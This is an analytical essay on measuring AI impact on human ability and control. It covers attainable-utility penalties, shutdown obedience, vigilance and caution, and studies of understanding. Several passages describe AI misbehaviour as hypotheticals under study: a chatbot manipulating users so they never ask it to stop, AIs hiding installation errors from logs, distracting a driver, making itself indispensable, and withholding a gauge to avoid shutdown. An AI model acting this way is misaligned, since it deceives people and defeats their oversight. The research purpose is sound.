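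They tested the idea in a simulation. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions, which give rewards with different probabilities but are equally good in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random. An AI that knows the person's values perfectly, and has no hidden aims, works out the best action at each step, suggests it and nudges its value. In the version they describe most fully, the nudge is 1/200 as strong as the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person still increasingly chooses a single action. Their average reward is also much higher than without the AI. The results were similar when the AI kept relying on the person's original values instead of updating its knowledge of them.

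A nudge that small can matter because it always pushes in the same direction, while random changes partly cancel out. If each random change has a size of 1, then 10,000 of them will typically move a value about 100 up or down from where it started. Over the same 10,000 steps, a nudge of 1/200 per step adds up to 50.

The simulated person could still take any of the four actions at the end, so attainable utility for the goal of taking each action would be unchanged. Attainable utility for getting reward would have risen, so a penalty on lost ability would not have applied. Mitelut and colleagues also sketch a case where the penalty could apply. An AI caring for a mouse removes harmful squares from the mouse's world, and then others, until the mouse has only what it needs to survive. The penalty would apply to this loss of options if the goal set included visiting the missing squares.

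Turner's account of manipulation gives the defender a partial reply. If the AI is going to talk someone out of a goal before they achieve it, their attainable utility for that goal falls now. This would cover a resident who wants quieter streets today but whom the AI will persuade to want bus stops instead by next month. It wouldn't cover the resident's children, who grow up with the AI and never think of wanting quieter streets.

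The simulation is weak evidence about real people, and Mitelut and colleagues call it relatively trivial. The four actions are equally good, so the simulated person loses nothing by giving up three of them. The AI's influence on their values is an assumption of the model. The person also learns only which actions have turned out well and has no wider picture of the world to lose, so the simulation can show choices narrowing but not understanding disappearing. It doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that AI systems of this kind are guaranteed to reduce human agency. A later version, *Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* (2024), makes a more cautious claim in its abstract, that agency preservation "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

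One reader objected that people want to choose among several good options, so an AI that learned human values would learn to preserve agency too. The reply was that agency needs priority over other values, probably outside the usual optimization, and that human values are too flexible to protect agency because biology sets no firm limit on how far those values can shrink.

Mitelut and colleagues propose a remedy close to a penalty on lost attainable utility. The AI would keep a list of a person's possible goals, work out how much each contributes to the person's agency, and lose reward for any action that removed or weakened one. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to make these judgements instead of people, because people can feel in control when they aren't. That might keep more options open, but people who rely on an AI to notice when options disappear have given up part of their understanding.

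## Whose choices and beliefs the measure should use

The two sides have often been talking about different quantities. Both ask how well people could achieve a goal, but they assume different things about what those people know, how well they reason and whether the AI is there to help. A small example shows how these quantities differ.

A chemical plant can make four dyes, and its control panel has four settings. Each setting makes a different dye, but which one depends on the day's temperature and raw materials. The operator has read these conditions for years and picks the right setting 90% of the time. Then an AI redesigns the plant to save energy. The panel still has four settings, but the operator can no longer tell what the conditions mean and has to guess, which works 25% of the time. The operator can also ask the AI for a dye, and the AI carries out these requests correctly 95% of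 the time.

There are four goals, one for each dye. Attainable utility is the probability of getting the dye one wants, and it is the same for all four.

| Whose ability | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows everything about the plant | 1 | 1 |
| A perfect reasoner who has only the operator's information | 1 | 1 if the AI publishes the new wiring diagram, 0.25 if it doesn't |
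| The real operator without the AI | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| The real operator with the AI | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The operator's own estimate | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If the measure assumes a person who knows everything about the plant, that person picks the right setting every time. A designer gets this version of the measure by copying the AUP formula and putting a person in the AI's place, as in the example of the forgotten safe code. The measured value would fall if the AI removed a setting, but a real person's ignorance can't lower it.

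Even a perfect reasoner needs information. Before the redesign, the old manual was enough. Suppose the AI publishes a 40,000-page wiring diagram of the new plant that no human can follow. The perfect reasoner works out the right setting from it and stays at 1. If the AI withholds the diagram, the perfect reasoner has to guess like everyone else. Blackwell's theorem assumes this kind of reasoner. A penalty based on such a reasoner would discourage secrecy but not complexity, and complexity is much of what worried Christiano.

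The real operator's unassisted ability, which is what they can do without the AI, falls by 0.65. The kitchen experiment measured something like this. Their assisted ability, which is what they can do with the AI, rises by 0.05, and the argument that AI can substitute for understanding relies on this number. Non-obstruction also uses the human policy and gives the same result as assisted ability, since the operator gets 0.95 with the AI on and would have stayed at 0.90 if nobody had switched it on.

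Believed ability is the operator's own estimate of their success rate. It starts at 0.90 because the operator knows their old success rate. It rises to 0.99 because they trust the AI to get 99% of requests right, and this estimate is 0.04 too high.

Whether a penalty would catch the redesign depends on whether it is based on the operator's loss of 0.65 or gain of 0.05. Two people could agree about the plant and do the arithmetic correctly, but still disagree about which number should set the penalty.

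Calculating either unassisted or assisted ability requires a model of what the operator would really do, and that model can be wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI's training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. If the operator in the model can read the 40,000 pages, the calculated unassisted ability will be 1 instead of 0.25. This error removes the penalty, so an AI that learns to avoid penalties has no reason to correct it.

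### When the AI can fail

The table assumes that the AI is always available. Suppose that on any given day it breaks down with probability q. If the operator notices and guesses, their chance of getting the right dye is

0.95(1 − q) + 0.25q

This falls below the old 0.90 only when q exceeds about 7.1%. If nobody notices the breakdown and the plant makes nothing, the chance is 0.95(1 − q), which falls below 0.90 when q exceeds about 5.3%. An AI that breaks down one day in 50, or 2% of the time, would therefore receive no penalty for lost assisted ability in either case.

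The two thresholds are close together because noticing a breakdown no longer helps the operator much. With q at 2%, noticing one adds 0.005 to the operator's chance of success, compared with 0.018 if the operator still had the old skill. People need to understand a system both to see that it has failed and to respond usefully.

Suppose the AI could also choose a second design that would leave the operator's skill intact. With q at 1%, the operator's overall chance would be 0.9495 under that design and 0.943 under the one that makes them guess. If assisted ability is only a limit, the AI may choose either design, since both exceed 0.90. If it is a target to raise, the AI will prefer the design that preserves the skill, but only by 0.0065, so a slightly larger energy saving from the other design would reverse the choice.

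A permanent breakdown matters much more. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that stops working, perhaps for good, as well as one that turns random or hostile. They want the assumed rate of such breakdowns to be higher than 1 − γ per step, where γ is the AI's discount factor for the future. If γ is 0.99 a day, the rate has to be above 1% a day. At exactly 1%, a simple discounted average puts about half the weight on the time after the AI has stopped. If the operator never relearns the plant, their average chance of success over the whole period is then about 0.60, and the redesign counts as a heavy loss.

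A reliable AI wouldn't really fail that often. The designers would be choosing the rate to make the AI preserve people's skills, and they would have to decide how much skill to preserve.

### What people believe they can achieve

Believed ability is the easiest version to measure, because one can ask people. It is also the most dangerous to reward, because the AI could raise the operator's estimate from 0.99 to 1 by showing a reassuring message on the panel.

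John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019). Let X be the things in the world that a person's goal is about, and let u(X) be a score for how well those things meet the goal. People can't see all of X, so they act on the score they expect given their beliefs about the world, which Wentworth wrote as E[u(X)]. Should an AI preserve the values that people can attain for E[u(X)] or for u(X)?

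Wentworth argued that preserving the estimate leads directly to deceit. If people can do something that makes them think they have achieved their goal, they count as able to achieve it. His example was a person who wants ghosts to be happy. This person can do things that will convince them many ghosts are happy, so their attainable utility is high even if there are no ghosts.

Turner agreed and added an example. Someone is about to drive off a cliff, and a smart AI can tell that they will realize this if they keep thinking. That realization would lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so the AI distracts them.

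Suppose the driver believes they have a 95% chance of getting home tonight. If they don't notice the cliff, their real chance is 0. If they do notice it, they will turn round and take a longer road, which gives them a 60% chance. Noticing the cliff therefore lowers their believed ability by 35 percentage points and raises their real ability by 60. An AI penalized for reducing believed ability would count warning the driver as harm.

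In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common training method, people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task, and the AI learns to produce the kind they prefer. Earlier analyses had assumed that people see everything the AI does. Lang and colleagues assumed that people see only part of it and fill in the rest from their beliefs. They then compared the AI that looks best to such a person with the AI that is actually best.

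They defined two ways the AI can go wrong, both compared with the AI that really is best. In deceptive inflation, people overestimate the AI's results by more on average, and its results look better. In overjustification, people underestimate its results by less, but the results are worse. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

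The theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what the person sees. It compares an AI that looks as good as possible but could be better with one that is as good as possible but could look better. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the second.

In one of their examples, an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the log a person reads. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the person thinks the AI either never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the errors. If the person considers hiding unlikely enough, the AI learns to hide its errors.

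If the plant's AI had to keep believed ability high, it could go wrong in both ways. If an operator trusted it too much, it would have a reason to conceal failed batches. If an operator thought it got only 80% of requests right, it would have a reason to spend half of each shift on demonstrations, and the plant would make less dye. However, the theorem is about judgements of what an AI has done, while the plant's measure is about what people could do, so the theorem supports Wentworth's warning but doesn't prove it.

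The gap between appearance and result depends on how well people understand the AI. Lang and colleagues point out that the gap would average zero for a person who knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, though they call this unrealistic. An AI can also take into account what people can't see. In four small tests, an AI that did this found the best behaviour three times, while one trained in the standard way never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, and the method required knowing exactly what the person believed.

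### Goals that match nothing real

Wentworth objected that the obvious alternative, preserving what people can really achieve, isn't always defined. If someone wants to make ghosts happy, for example, it's unclear what it would mean to preserve their ability to do so, because no action makes ghosts happier or less happy.

He set out the difficulty at more length in *The Pointers Problem*. People's goals mostly concern things they infer rather than see directly, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. An AI that adopts a person's picture of the world may make bad predictions, but if it uses its own better picture, the things the person cares about may not appear in it.

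The post also shows how an AI can go badly wrong by learning from people's estimates. Suppose an AI asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. People give a low rank to a world whose pictures include mass graves, but they miss a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI could conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

Ordinary goals can raise the same problem as goals about ghosts when a redesign removes the things they refer to. Suppose the operator always tried to keep the red line from contaminating the blue line, but the new plant makes every dye in one vessel and has no lines. It is unclear whether the operator can still achieve that goal. If designers drop goals that no longer apply, the AI can avoid the penalty by rebuilding the plant until none of the operator's old goals make sense. If they count such goals as lost, the measure penalizes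 the AI for making a chore unnecessary.

One reader of *The Pointers Problem* argued that people already know how to deal with the discovery that something they valued isn't real, and proposed that the AI deal with it in the way they would endorse on reflection. The AI should also use the beliefs they would endorse, since their everyday beliefs are often flawed. If it relied on its own beliefs instead, people could have good reason not to trust its plans, even if it had learned their values perfectly. For example, its plans might depend on a belief that the moon is made of blue cheese.

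Kaj Sotala, another commenter on TurnTrout's post, gave a historical example of such a repair. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above their land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Aeroplanes made this unworkable, because a transcontinental flight would have trespassed on countless properties. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala guessed that lawmakers had revised the idea of owning land by asking what people wanted from it, and a plane flying high enough didn't interfere with that.

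But those lawmakers knew what an aeroplane was. The operator doesn't understand the new plant well enough to say what should replace the goal of clean lines. The AI could work out what the operator would say if they learned about the plant, but then a person who doesn't understand the plant has to trust the AI's answer.

For goals that do match something real, Wentworth's dilemma is easier to escape, because the measure can use different beliefs for different purposes. Designers need accurate beliefs to judge whether someone has achieved a goal, and the person's actual beliefs, mistakes included, to predict what they will do. For example, a distracted driver heading for a cliff will keep going and has no chance of getting home, while a driver who notices the cliff has a 60% chance, so the AI scores higher by letting the driver notice. But if the designers also used idealized beliefs to predict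 what the operator would do, they would again be modeling a perfect reasoner, and the calculation would leave out the operator's ignorance.

Even this doesn't guarantee honesty, because a false belief sometimes helps people get what they want, as it did for the human who never found the expired food. Heitzig and Potham expect that when the truth would leave people able to achieve less, their AI might mislead them about how others will behave.

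Turner took a different approach. He conceded that the formal definitions weren't good enough to serve as an AI's explicit objective. AUP was meant to avoid this problem by penalizing behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people. The AI would then, in practice, leave people able to get what they want without having to model what they want. Such an AI doesn't need any of the five numbers. But the penalty also gives it no particular reason to protect the operator, who lost their skill without the AI seizing any power.

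### Testing people without the AI

The natural fix seems to be to measure unassisted ability, which is what people could do if the AI were switched off today and everything it has built stayed in place. In the plant, unassisted ability fell from 0.90 to 0.25, and that result doesn't depend on a guess about how often the AI breaks down.

But this test also counts against calculators, which Turner listed among the things that don't obstruct anyone. Suppose a bookkeeper used to get 95% of sums right on paper. After ten years with a calculator, they get 99.9% right with it and 60% without it. Their unassisted accuracy has fallen by 35 percentage points, though their accounts are more accurate than before. The test would also count against satellite navigation and translation software. Things people can do only with the AI wouldn't count at all, so delegation could never appear as a benefit.

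A compromise is to give unassisted ability some weight w and assisted ability the rest. The plant's redesign then counts as a loss when w is above 7.1%, by the same arithmetic as for a breakdown that the operator notices. The calculator counts as a loss when w is above about 12.3%. A weight of 10% would therefore count the redesign as a loss but not the calculator.

This success depends on the particular numbers used. Suppose a driver used to reach the right address 97% of the time with a paper map, and now does so 99% of the time with satellite navigation and 50% without it. The change counts as a loss when w is above about 4.1%, so it would count as one at a weight of 10%, because the paper map already worked well and satellite navigation improved on it only a little. The weighted figure compares the size of the gain with the size of the loss, but the designers can't learn from either whether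 the skill was worth keeping.

Designers could also give people time to relearn before testing them. The bookkeeper would be back to 95% after a week of practice, while the operator could study the 40,000 pages for a month and still have to guess. This is a better reason to treat the two cases differently, since only the operator has lost something they can't get back. But like the one-year deadline for goals of knowing, it would allow the slow loss in the town, and people wouldn't have a year to relearn when a main bursts.

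The most promising version of the test covers only a few goals. The designers might require that people can shut the plant down safely without the AI and can tell when it has made the wrong dye. The bookkeeper could forget long multiplication without affecting either ability. But, as with goals of knowing, somebody has to choose which goals to include.

### Which goals to count

A broad goal set was supposed to make such a list unnecessary. When Turner asked other researchers in 2019 why they doubted impact measures would help, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna said her main concern was irrelevant factors. She expected a measure built on random goals would, in the real world, mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. People don't care about these arrangements, and nearly any action changes them.

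Turner disagreed because he thought more power makes most goals, however arbitrary, easier to achieve. If an AI gained a great deal of power, its attainable utility would change for a wide range of goals, so the content of the goals might hardly matter.

That reply is about the AI's own power and is weaker for a measure of human ability. A very powerful AI might be able to arrange air molecules, but the operator never could, whether or not they understood the plant. Suppose one goal in 1,000 concerns the dyes and the operator's ability to achieve the others doesn't depend on understanding the plant. The redesign then lowers average unassisted ability by only 0.00065. A larger λ would offset this small effect, but it would also magnify every accidental change in the other 999 goals.

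Krakovna's warning therefore weakens the claim that most goals require people to choose actions that fit their situation. The claim is plausible for the goals people actually have, but probably false for goals drawn at random from everything that could happen.

She considered making the AI unable to perceive air molecules, so that it couldn't tell those arrangements apart. But some things people care about, such as poisonous gas in a room, are also hard to perceive. She thought it more promising to choose goals that cover a broad enough sample of what people care about and hope that protecting these would protect the rest. This would take some knowledge of human values, but she thought it would probably be easier than learning them in full.

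Commenters on TurnTrout's post disagreed about how much an AI would need to know about people to measure its impact on them. One, riceissa, argued that it would need a detailed understanding of their values and the concepts they use, and that without this it would either do nothing or make many mistakes. riceissa also questioned what an impact measure would add if researchers could give an AI that understanding. Matthew Barnett replied that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, while including slightly wrong goals in a penalty might do little harm. He cited Turner and colleagues' finding that AUP tends to protect the correct goal even when the penalty doesn't include it.

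That finding is encouraging for physical damage, because many goals depend on the same physical conditions, such as a clean floor. Fewer goals may depend on any one piece of knowledge. A set could contain dozens of goals that involve using the dyes on ordinary days, but none that depend on what the operator knew about a rare and dangerous reaction. Turner and colleagues tested the AI's abilities, not people's, so their result can't settle whether the finding extends to people's knowledge.

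The number of goals on each subject also affects the measure. Heitzig and Potham observe that designers can distort their measure by dividing some goals into many more variations than others, or by making some much broader. Suppose the set contains one goal of getting a dye and one of shutting the plant down by hand. The redesign raises assisted ability for the first by 0.05 and lowers the operator's ability to do the second from 0.9 to 0, so the total falls by 0.85. If the designers list 19 shades of dye as separate goals, each with a gain of 0.05, the gains add up to 0.95 and the total rises by 0.05.

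As a remedy, they consider counting every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The result depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states. A model that records only which dye came out would give four goals, while one that also records the temperature of every pipe would give millions, nearly all of them about things as irrelevant to the operator as Krakovna's air molecules.

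## Whether keeping options open amounts to keeping control

Suppose the designers choose sensible goals, model people accurately and find that the town's residents can still achieve everything on the list. The residents have kept their options, but control also includes being able to change course later, and they may not find out that they have lost this until they try. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyzes how ability and control are related for one such choice, whether to shut an AI down.

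### The shutdown problem

Their model has five steps. The AI makes a first decision, which may influence the person. The person either asks for shutdown or lets the AI continue. The AI decides how to respond. It then shuts down or keeps running, and the person ends up better or worse off.

Carey and Everitt give the example of a highly capable future chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. It can steer the conversation so that the person never asks to stop. If they do ask, it can open a new window and keep talking. Their model separates the AI's response from the shutdown itself because an AI might agree to stop but be unable to, for instance if it has already set up other AI systems to continue its work.

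The person is in a good position if the AI meets three conditions. One is obedience, which means that if the person asks for shutdown, the AI and any systems it has created shut down with probability 1. This must hold even for requests the person never makes. Otherwise, an AI that nobody asks to shut down would count as obedient, whatever it would have done if asked.

Vigilance concerns the person, but the AI has to ensure it. A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever

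expected value if the AI continues < expected value if it shuts down

where both expectations use the information the person has and the AI's real behaviour. A vigilant person may also ask more often than necessary.

Caution means that the expected value of shutting the AI down is at least 0, where 0 is whatever level of welfare the designers treat as neutral. Without this condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

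Together, the conditions guarantee that the person ends up, on average, at or above the neutral level of 0. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, the person asks for shutdown and the AI shuts down. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The person therefore does at least as well as if the AI had always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down would give an average of 0 or more.

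### Serving people without listening to them

An AI might instead shut down whenever continuing would leave the person worse off, whether or not they ask it to. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. A practical advantage is that nobody has to supervise the AI constantly.

Suppose half of the chatbot's users value the conversation at 1, the other half value it at −1, and ending it is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys users without manipulating them is worth 1/2 on average, which is also its value in Carey and Everitt's model. A second chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they would otherwise have asked for, then does the opposite of what they ask. Users who dislike the conversation still get out of it and users who enjoy it continue, so this chatbot is also worth 1/2. It is shutdown aligned even though it disobeys every request.

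The difference appears when people change their minds. Carey and Everitt consider a person who comes to want simply to be obeyed but otherwise behaves as before. The manipulative chatbot is worth −1 to this person, while shutting it down is worth 0. The chatbot had served the person's old values perfectly well only because it had worked out what they were.

An AI that is unsure what people want has more reason to listen to them. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned AI must keep people vigilant and follow the shutdown requests they actually make if it remains uncertain enough about their values, is cautious, can bring about its own shutdown, and doesn't shut down every time. That protection could weaken as the AI learns. After twenty years of bus-stop requests, the town's AI may be fairly sure what the residents want.

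It could also weaken as people forget. Carey and Everitt discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a person's values from their actions and tries to serve those values. Such an AI has an incentive to follow a person who gives the best possible instructions, but may ignore one who is less rational. If the residents' instructions get worse as they lose track of how the town works, the AI will have less reason to follow them.

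### What the theorem connects

Turner's version of non-obstruction compares switching an AI on with leaving it off. Carey and Everitt compare letting it run with shutting it down, then repeat the comparison supposing the person had different values and behaved accordingly. For example, someone who comes to like a chatbot may stop asking it to end the conversation.

Their Theorem 14 states that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the person remains vigilant in every circumstance where they were vigilant before.

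One direction of the proof starts with an obedient AI. It shuts down on request whatever the person values, so it stays obedient if their values change. The proof assumes the person also stays vigilant, so they will stop the AI whenever it is worse than shutdown. They therefore can't do worse on average than if it had shut down.

For the other direction, suppose the AI disobeys one request in 1,000. Carey and Everitt construct a set of values on which disobedience is as bad as the proof requires. If the AI is worth 1 when it obeys and −10,000 when it doesn't, its average value is about −9, so the person would have been better off shutting it down. A similar construction works for lapses in vigilance, so any lapse, however rare, makes the AI obstructive for a person with certain values.

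This supports those who expect that penalizing an AI for reducing people's ability to achieve their goals will also protect their control. For an AI to leave people able to pursue a wide enough range of values, they must be able to stop it and must ask it to stop when they need to. This standard rules out an AI that serves only the values people have today, as the manipulative chatbot did.

But the argument needs values with unlimited stakes. In a practical goal set, each goal is scored between 0 and 1, so rare lapses can barely lower the average. Suppose people achieve a goal 90% of the time after shutting the AI down and 95% of the time with it running, except that once in 1,000 times it disobeys and they get nothing. Their average with the AI running is still about 0.949. An AI could therefore be non-obstructive for every goal in the set and still sometimes disobey.

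The theorem's restriction to changes that preserve vigilance is a more serious limit. Suppose the residents' children come to care about sleeping well, and the AI runs empty buses past their windows all night to keep the timetable simple. The children blame their tiredness on the weather, although they have enough information to work out that the buses are the cause. If the lost sleep makes the AI worse for them than shutdown, they should ask for shutdown, but they don't. Their parents were vigilant without doing anything, because the AI was good for them and they had no reason to ask for shutdown. The change of values has therefore ended vigilance, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, which is exactly the kind the two sides disagree about.

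Even when people remain vigilant, they may understand very little. Carey and Everitt point out that a person can be vigilant by always asking for shutdown. They would never fail to ask when shutdown was needed, even if they knew nothing about the AI.

People can also be vigilant because they lack information. Suppose the town's water is worth 1 on a normal day and −20 on the one day in 100 when it is contaminated, and shutting the AI down is worth 0. With a working gauge, the residents shut the AI down on the bad days and average 0.99. If the AI removes the gauge, they can't tell the days apart, and letting the AI run is worth 0.79 on average. That is better than 0, so they are vigilant even though they never ask for shutdown. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious AI which ensures vigilance cannot withhold information to avoid shutdown. In this example, that is true only in the sense that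 the AI can't hide being harmful on average.

A penalty on lost ability could do better here. The residents' expected result has fallen by 0.2, and a measure that used the town with its gauge as the baseline would detect that drop. Carey and Everitt instead compare the AI with its own shutdown, which misses the drop.

### An AI that nobody can afford to switch off

Theorem 14 leaves out caution. An AI can be non-obstructive because shutting it down has become disastrous.

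Suppose the town's services were worth 10 a day when its own engineers ran them, and are worth 12 with the AI. The engineers have gone, so the services would be worth 4 if the AI were shut down today. A vigilant resident therefore has no reason to ask for a shutdown. This remains true even if the AI's work deteriorates until the services are worth 6, because shutting it down would still reduce their value to 4.

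Turner's comparison with leaving the AI off from the start would detect the deterioration once the value fell below 10. But it would detect nothing while the value stayed at 12, even though the residents had already lost the means to manage without the AI.

Caution can detect that earlier loss, depending on where the designers set the neutral level. If they set it at 10, the old standard of service, the AI violates caution as soon as shutting it down would leave the town with less than 10. If they set it at 3, enough to keep people alive, the AI still satisfies caution when shutting it down would leave the town with 4. Caution in effect sets a minimum for what people would have without the AI. It resembles a test of unassisted ability, but it concerns the person's actual values rather than a whole set of goals.

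Carey and Everitt observe that suddenly switching off an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. They suggest that, ideally, an AI that shuts down should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. In the town, nobody is left who could take over the pumps, so even an AI that obeyed a shutdown request perfectly could not return control without first spending months training people.

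### Options at someone else's discretion

Most people depend on systems they can neither run nor switch off, but this doesn't make them feel unfree. Sen considered the relation between freedom and control in *Liberty as Control* (1982) and in a paper the following year. In *Capability and Freedom* (2001), Pettit explains Sen's position by distinguishing decisive choices from decisive preferences. A person's choice is decisive if what happens depends on what they choose. Their preference is decisive if what happens depends on what they would have chosen, even if somebody else makes the choice.

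One of Sen's examples is an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know the patient wouldn't want it, although they think this makes recovery less likely. Another is a pedestrian whom the police protect from muggers. Neither is exercising control, but Sen thought that both had a kind of liberty. He wrote, "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate". The economist Robert Sugden was one of several critics who thought Sen's account of liberty misleading, and his *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) argued that Sen's defence of it in the later paper failed.

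On Sen's account, the residents seem to be free, because they want a bus stop and get one because they want it. Pettit accepts that freedom requires people's preferences to be decisive, but not necessarily their choices. He adds that people must get what they want because they want it, not by luck, and that they must also be able to get the alternative if they prefer it. Without that last condition, a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison.

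A goal set handles this second condition well, as it does the fox and the grapes. Ordinary consumer theory handles it badly because, as Sen (1987) complained in *Freedom of Choice*, the value of a range of options in that theory depends only on the best one in it. A shopper who loses every option except the favourite therefore counts as no worse off.

Pettit also requires that people's options not depend on someone else's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to give his poor subjects food, excellent teachers, subsidized helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. They can use or refuse these things as they like. Pettit thinks they still lack freedom, however likely the ruler is to remain generous, because nothing binds him to continue. Pettit calls this view of freedom non-domination and traces it to the republican tradition.

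Attainable utility can't measure that difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the ruler will stop paying for hospital treatment next year. In a neighbouring country, people have a legal right to treatment, and there is a 1% chance that an administrative failure will prevent them from getting it. Someone's attainable utility for being treated is 0.99 in both countries, but the ruler's subjects may have to flatter the ruler to keep their treatment.

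Pettit's favourite illustration in later work is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Qizilbash recounts in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* that Nora's husband lets her do nearly anything she likes within the conventions of the time. He forbids her macaroons, but she eats them anyway. Pettit considers her unfree because her husband could restrict her more whenever he wanted. Qizilbash adds that by the end of the play she has also come to doubt her own wishes. She tells her husband that she acquired his tastes, or pretended to. Her wide range of options had not given her the understanding to judge them, and she leaves to educate herself and learn about the world.

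An obedient AI is not much like the ruler or the husband, because it has no discretion to refuse a shutdown request. But the company that maintains it might have that discretion, and the residents may be unable to tell whose instructions the AI is following.

Non-domination doesn't require everyone to run their own pumps, though. Pettit allows that people can have virtual control over an arrangement they leave to others. They don't intervene while it gives them what they want, but they would review and change it if it stopped. He also allows some people to exercise this control for others, as consumer activists do for shoppers who never attend a meeting. A few engineers who understood the north main might therefore preserve virtual control for the whole town. But somebody has to notice that the results have changed, and nobody in the town can do that.

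Sen replied to Pettit that effective power matters in its own right. He described three situations involving a disabled woman. In the first, nobody helps her and she can't leave her house. In the second, willing volunteers always help her, and in the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. In both of these, she can go out whenever she likes. On the republican view, she is unfree in the second situation as well as the first, because the volunteers could stop coming. Sen thought this missed something important, since with the volunteers she really can go out.

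Some historical evidence supports this reply. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen notes that male life expectancy in England and Wales rose by 1.2 years between 1931 and 1941, and by 6.5 years between 1941 and 1951. He attributes much of the faster rise to rationing, public distribution of food and the new National Health Service. People became freer to live long lives through systems that few of them ran. This was a gain even though they depended on officials for it.

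Sen's example shows that ability matters, but also that a person can have the same ability with less control. The woman can go out equally easily with volunteers or with servants, but only the servants have to obey her. A penalty on lost ability would not apply to a move from servants to volunteers. Qizilbash suggests a way to distinguish the two cases without adopting Pettit's view. If depending on goodwill undermines the woman's self-respect, she is less able to achieve self-respect with the volunteers. Designers could likewise add goals such as "get to work without relying on anyone's favour", but, as with the goals of knowing, they would have to think of them in advance.

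### One measure or several

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues a task with obedience, vigilance and caution as separate constraints. They admit that checking vigilance and caution exactly requires knowing what people really value, and that designers who knew this could build an AI to pursue it directly. They therefore look for approximations. They suggest AUP to help with caution, because it favours small or reversible effects. For vigilance they suggest quite different tools, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or training an AI to spell out the consequences of its plan.

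Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a similar division in the AI's objective. A corrigible AI is one that stays open to correction and shutdown. Nayebi's has five terms, each with its own weight. In order of priority, they reward the AI for:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting;
2. leaving the off switch as likely to work as it would have been;
3. saying only true things;
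4. having little impact, according to a version of AUP for an AI that can't see everything;
5. doing its task.

The weights stop the AI from sacrificing a high priority for a lower one. Suppose truthfulness has a weight of 6, low impact 5 and the task 1. The truthfulness term is 1 if everything the AI says is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie lowers the total by 12 points. The low-impact term ranges from −1 to 0 and the task term, in this example, from −1 to 1. Lying could therefore gain the AI at most 5 + 2 = 7 points on the other two terms, so it doesn't lie. The AI still maximizes a single total, but success at the task can't outweigh dishonesty. In a total of people's abilities, nothing stops some gains from outweighing more important losses.

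Nayebi ranks his low-impact term fourth of five, below separate terms for honesty and the off switch. If preserving ability protected both of those by itself, he could have relied on the low-impact term. This is a modest reason to doubt that one measure is enough. Nayebi's theorem shows that the five terms together make an AI corrigible in his model, not that each is necessary. His low-impact term, like AUP itself, also doesn't measure what people can achieve.

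The separate terms don't protect understanding either, even when combined. The truthfulness term penalizes false statements but not silence, so an AI receives no penalty for telling people nothing or for giving the dye plant's operator an accurate 40,000-page wiring diagram.

Nayebi also proves that an AI can be corrigible without benefiting people, and the reverse. To show that his AI benefits people on balance, he relies on Carey and Everitt's result about the three conditions. His design makes the AI obedient, but he assumes caution and the person's vigilance, whereas Carey and Everitt require the AI to ensure that the person is vigilant. Nayebi's AI earns its full reward for waiting even if the residents approve every request without reading it, and in that case the guarantee of benefit no longer applies to them.

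## How far human ability depends on understanding

Residents who approve every request without reading it may still have running water and punctual buses. How much they could lose depends on how closely people's abilities are tied to their understanding. Researchers have studied parts of that question in laboratories, classrooms, clinics and a software company.

Most of these studies measure one or two of three things: assisted ability (how well people perform with help from an AI), unassisted ability (how well they perform without it), and tested comprehension (how well they answer questions about what they did). Tested comprehension is an imperfect measure of understanding, because a quiz can miss knowledge that people use but can't put into words.

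### Improving a wheel

*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can keep improving a device without learning how it works. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping rail. Participants tried to make it faster by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. According to CNRS, the French national research organization, the wheel goes faster if the weights sit close to the axle, which reduces its resistance to being spun. It also accelerates more if its centre of mass is higher.

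The participants worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed the settings and speeds from the last two on to the next person. They also took a test in which they judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. As Derex and colleagues had predicted, the wheels got faster along the chain, but test scores did not improve.

Copying can improve the wheel even if nobody knows why, provided each person starts from the faster of two inherited settings and makes small changes. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review of experiments of this kind, concludes that people need only copy successful solutions selectively for such improvement to occur.

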